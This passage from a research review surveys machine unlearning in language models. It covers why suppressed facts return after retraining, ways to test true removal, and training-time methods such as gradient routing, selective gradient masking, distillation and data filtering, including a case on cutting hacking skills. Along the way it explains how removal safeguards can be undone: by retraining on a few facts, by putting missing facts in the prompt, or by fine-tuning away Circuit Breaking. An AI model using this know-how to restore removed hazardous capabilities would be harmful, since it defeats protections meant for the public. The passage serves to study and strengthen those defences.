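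Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing only the shared part of the weight change. In the small network, this almost entirely restored the old facts. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared shift prevented the collapse, and in a pre-trained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts. If the new training had damaged each fact separately, removing a single direction should not have restored them all at once. But nobody had tried to make these models forget, so the result doesn't show that unlearning methods work the same way.

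### Choosing between the two explanations

The two explanations partly agree. In Palit and colleagues' network, the shared part of the keys makes the facts overlap and also lets one shift hide them all. Questions in the same form also produce similar activations in a language model, so Stone and Jupp's formula would predict that relearning some of the answers recovers others too. The explanations differ on whether the part specific to each fact has survived.

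They also make different predictions about the number of retraining facts, although none of these papers uses the number to compare them. Suppose a linear network has keys like those above and unlearning shifts its weights only along $\mu$. After the network relearns $m$ facts, the share of the shift that still affects the others is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+\alpha m}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, 75% of the shift remains after relearning one fact, 23% after ten and 3% after a hundred, regardless of how many facts were hidden. If the drift is random and the inputs are unrelated, recovery instead grows in proportion to the number of relearned facts, and relearning a hundred would remove only a tenth of the error in a network with 1,000 weights. To tell these cases apart, researchers could hide sets of different sizes and retrain on 10, 100 or 1,000 facts from each. Deeb and Roger always retrained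 on four fifths of a set, and Zheng and colleagues on half, so their results can't distinguish the two.

Shared suppression currently looks like the better explanation for the recovery of knowledge from pre-training. It accounts for the return of independent facts, the effect of gibberish and the success of questions in the same form. Overlapping storage probably contributes too, and may contribute more when a model is close to its capacity. Gradient ascent may have actually removed the birthdays that stayed lost, but the model had only just learned those facts.

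### Testing for true removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. An unlearning method has fully removed the fact if the weights afterwards give no clue to which year was correct. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them must be zero:

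$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model's weights still hold information after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger use the model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining as a proxy. High accuracy shows that the weights still held the information, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was gone, because a different kind of retraining might have recovered it.

Tests without retraining can also be misleading. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) finds that small changes near a model's output can ruin its scores while its internal features stay intact. It also describes a case in which forgetting seemed irreversible and the model still worked, so lasting removal may be possible. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) finds that a suppressed feature in a small network can sit just below the threshold at which a unit responds. Resetting one number to its earlier value then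 partly exposes the feature, but this depends on which parts of the network can still learn. The paper cautions that language models may behave differently.

Another approach compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. By this measure, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) finds that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot. On TOFU, their output probabilities differed from those of a retrained model by 0.7 to 1.2 on a standard scale, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour. If an unlearned model gives an answer a lower probability than the retrained model does, it is suppressing the answer, and the low probability may reveal what the model had learned.

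A model can relearn facts quickly even if unlearning truly removed them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which a model contains no information about a dataset and still learns it in a single training step. Relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of whether the facts were removed. Testing on facts outside the retraining data avoids this problem, but only if they are independent of the facts in that data. Deeb and Roger point out that they couldn't test the removal of a skill such as programming this way, because practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

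## Training a model so that some knowledge can be removed

Unlearning does less damage when a model stores the unwanted knowledge apart from the rest, as Wybitul and colleagues found with models that kept biology more separate. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this separation, so some researchers give the unwanted knowledge its own weights during training and delete those weights at the end, or they copy the wanted abilities into a new network. The simplest alternative is to leave the unwanted text out of the training data.

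### Sending updates to chosen weights

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which examples change which weights. The network processes each example as usual, but during back-propagation the program multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a number. Multiplying by one leaves the update unchanged, and multiplying by zero blocks it. They remove knowledge in three steps.

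1. Add new units to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forget set, reduce or even reverse the updates to the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new units, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. They judged each method by how little the model regained when retrained on 64 of these stories. When they labelled the whole forget set, leaving it out of training worked best. Routing did about as well as RMU, the method that pushes activations in a random direction, after allowing for the general damage that routing caused. That damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

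When some of the tree stories had no label, routing worked better than leaving stories out. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the new units help predict tree stories, they also reduce the error on unlabelled ones, so the other weights have less to learn. (The direct pathway in the 1996 reading network similarly lost its exceptions because another source already supplied the answer.) In a larger model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. Absorption didn't occur in a rival design that sent each story through only one of two separate blocks, because an unlabelled tree story went through the block for other stories, which then had to learn it.

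A test on hazardous biology gave weaker results. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units multiplied the model's perplexity by about 5 on hazardous biology text and by about 7 on ordinary web pages. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web pages and up to 20 steps on two of the biology documents. This left perplexity on the biology text 20% higher than before the deletion, and perplexity on web pages 3% higher. The routing had isolated some knowledge of biology, but most of the initial rise in perplexity came from general damage that a little training repaired.

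### Biology in a small set of weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking through Anthropic's fellowship programme and described it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer. A classifier sorts the training text, and the training code treats each kind differently.

- Text that is clearly about the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
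- Text that clearly isn't about it runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Uncertain text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero for good.

In the main test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for those articles. They compared this model with two trained on filtered text. The "weak" filter removed only the biology articles, while the "strict" filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which contain some biology.

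The masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On the neighbouring sciences, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It therefore learned some medicine and chemistry while learning less of the related biology. On general subjects, its performance dropped by as much as if it had been trained with about 5% less computing power.

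The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed about two thirds as much text to relearn biology as an ordinary model is trained on. After RMU, a tenth was enough. Masking didn't clearly beat filtering on this measure. It did slightly better than weak filtering, but this may be because the masked model was worse at general text. When the researchers started from a weakly filtered model that was equally poor at general text, the two did equally well late in retraining. All these results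 are based on how well a model predicts biology text, because models of this size are too weak for tests like WMDP to be informative.

The better argument for masking is that real labels contain mistakes. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens. The share of the unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny, and the trend may not continue.

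Spanish is hard to filter out because the model can learn some of the same grammar and vocabulary from every Spanish story the filter misses. If the filter misses one document about a particular strain, the model can learn only what that document contains, and it may not retain a fact that appears once. Missed documents should therefore matter less for rare arbitrary facts than for regularities, though Shilov and colleagues didn't compare the two.

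### Reserved units for each document

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, wanted to stop a model from memorizing particular documents without losing what it learns from them about language in general. They first trained a model in the ordinary way on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In another version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. After training, they looked for the units responsible for the repeated material and removed them. This damaged the model less when the material was random than when it was a natural story. We would expect this difference if arbitrary items share less with the rest of a model's knowledge.

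They then tried a simple form of gradient masking, in which repeated stories could change only a reserved set of units and the other stories could change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, because most of its units could learn nothing from the repeated stories, not even ordinary English. Removing the reserved units also made the model worse at new stories, because the other units had come to depend on their output during training. This effect grew as training went on. Selective gradient masking guards against this dependence by setting the reserved weights to zero for some of the text.

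Ghosal and colleagues' own method extends the approach that Maini and others used to hold planted labels in an image network, and it doesn't block any updates.

1. Give every document an identification number.
2. In each feed-forward block, keep 70% of the units on for all documents.
3. Use the document's number to choose 30% of the remaining units, and switch on the same ones every time that document comes up.
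4. After training, switch off all the units that were not shared.

General patterns build up in the shared units because every document reinforces them. The details of one story also enter the shared units, but other documents partly overwrite them before the story comes up again. The details last in the story's own units because fewer documents interfere there. Those units then reduce the model's error on the story, so training adjusts the shared units less to fit it.

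An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With this method, the loss was about two thirds that of a model that hadn't memorized them, so much memorized material remained in the shared units. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models performed about as well on new text as ordinarily trained ones. The method held up when the identification numbers were wrong 10% of the time but worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues leave testing its resistance to deliberate extraction for future work, so nobody knows how much retraining would bring the stories back.

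### A memory that developers can switch off

A developer can also build a model with a separate memory from the start. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such memory, Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University built to make models more efficient, not to remove knowledge. An ordinary model can take six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one particular person. Engram fetches an entry for a familiar phrase in one step.

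1. Take the last two and the last three tokens of the text, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn each of these short phrases into row numbers in several large tables, and fetch the numbers stored in those rows.
3. From the fetched numbers, calculate a key $k$ and a value $v$. Compare the key with the model's current activations $h$, after rescaling both to a standard size:

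$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

4. Add roughly $\alpha v$ to the activations.

Here $d$ is the length of the lists $h$ and $k$, and $\sigma$ keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If an entry doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the entry has little effect. Training adjusts the table entries along with the other weights.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the memory, and compared it with a model of the same size without a memory. The memory raised the score on trivia questions from 48.8% to 50.7%. It raised the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks by more, from 50.9% to 55.9%, apparently because the early layers no longer had to recognize phrases.

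When Cheng and colleagues switched the memory off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This looks like the separation between facts and skills that ordinary training doesn't provide. But the model had never run without its memory, so general disruption may account for some of the loss. That would make results hard to interpret for tasks that mix abilities, so they concentrate on these two kinds of test.

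The memory also stores phrases rather than facts, so a model that can no longer identify the Princess of Wales will fail questions about her even if the answers are elsewhere in its weights. Some entries are for stock expressions such as "By the way", which are part of general English. To use such a memory for unlearning, developers would need to delete chosen entries and then test whether retraining restores the knowledge. Switching off the whole memory can't show whether deleting chosen entries would work.

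### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) found that it can also keep knowledge suppressed in the teacher from passing to the student.

The first experiment used models with 100 million parameters. The teacher had learned English but no Korean. One student started from the weights of a model that knew both languages, and the other started from random weights. After distillation, both gave almost the same outputs as the teacher, in Korean as well as English. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean. The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster, while the other was about as slow as the teacher. The same thing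 happened in arithmetic, with a teacher that could add and subtract but not multiply or divide. Two models can therefore behave alike even when only one still holds the unwanted knowledge.

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from an existing model has no such teacher, so Lee and colleagues made one by applying RMU or another standard unlearning method to the original model. They then trained a student with random initial weights to copy the teacher's outputs on ordinary, unlabelled text. The student relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never encountered them. Since the student received only the teacher's outputs, this is good evidence that much of what ordinary unlearning leaves behind is in the weights and hardly affects the outputs.

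Training a new model from scratch is expensive. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights of the usual starting size. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student keeps 40% of each weight and gets noise at 6% of the usual starting size. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more distillation to restore the wanted abilities. At its strongest, the method produced a student that resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

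The results were less clear for WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The method slowed the return of knowledge about biology and computer security, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

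### Leaving the text out

A model that never trains on hazardous text has no knowledge from it to suppress or delete. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed specialist terms from hazardous biology papers and searched every training document for them. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two of the terms. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase, which used more instructive and specialized text. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase it removed only the suspicious documents that a small trained classifier confirmed, about 5% of the documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

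Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score far above chance (25%) without knowing any biology. To measure the effect of filtering more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and filtering didn't measurably reduce their general abilities.

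The filtered models also resisted retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve their answers about hazardous biology, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations for hazardous text. This fits the view that relearning after unlearning often just restores suppressed knowledge, since a filtered model has none to restore.

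In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to retrain it on would be harder. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

Someone may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they had kept general biology and the ability to read. Shumailov and colleagues predicted this weakness for any method that removes knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to affect gradient masking too. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but no combination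 of defences withstood retraining and the abstracts together. Supplying facts in the prompt is less of a danger when they are hard to find. If they're easy to find, the person may not need the model to look them up, but a model that can combine them into a plan could still be a real help.

### When other data teach the same thing

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They point out that models trained on text without toxic language were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

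This fits part of the prediction about facts and skills, but Lee and colleagues' results show that the division isn't simply between facts and rules. Multiplication and Korean grammar both follow rules, yet models that never trained on them had to learn them from scratch. The models hadn't learned them from the rest of their training data, just as they wouldn't have learned a stranger's birthday from it. Training on some multiplication examples helps a model with others, but training on English web pages and on addition and subtraction problems helps very little. If a hazardous skill is mostly a new use of ordinary science or programming, a model can learn much more of it from the data a developer wants to keep, so leaving out the hazardous examples should achieve less.

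Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released commercially in October 2026, offers some evidence. Moonshot wanted to publish the model's weights without making hacking much easier, so it left material related to cyberattacks out of both the training text and the tasks used for reinforcement learning (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The table shows how many tasks three models solved in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

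| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The version without the cuts solved 57 percentage points more of the tasks than K3, and the released version kept 48 of those points, or about five sixths of the improvement. This would be expected if exploiting a flaw depends mostly on reading code, finding mistakes and testing ideas, which ordinary programming also teaches. Still, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If the test contains many easy tasks, the scores could understate the difference in skill.

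One comparison between two versions of a product can't prove the prediction. Moonshot may have missed much of the relevant material. The model may also have learned some of it earlier, since K3.1 Pro builds on K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the two share a base and differ mainly in their later training. Leaving material out of that later training can't remove what the base already contains. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the first step of training.

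The comparison also didn't test factual knowledge. If leaving out the material lowered the model's score on obscure facts about particular attacks far more than its score on exploiting flaws, that would be good evidence that skills are harder to remove. If both scores fell by the same small amount, a better explanation would be that the filter missed some of the material or that the model had already learned it at an earlier stage of training. Moonshot could find out by giving both versions the same factual questions.
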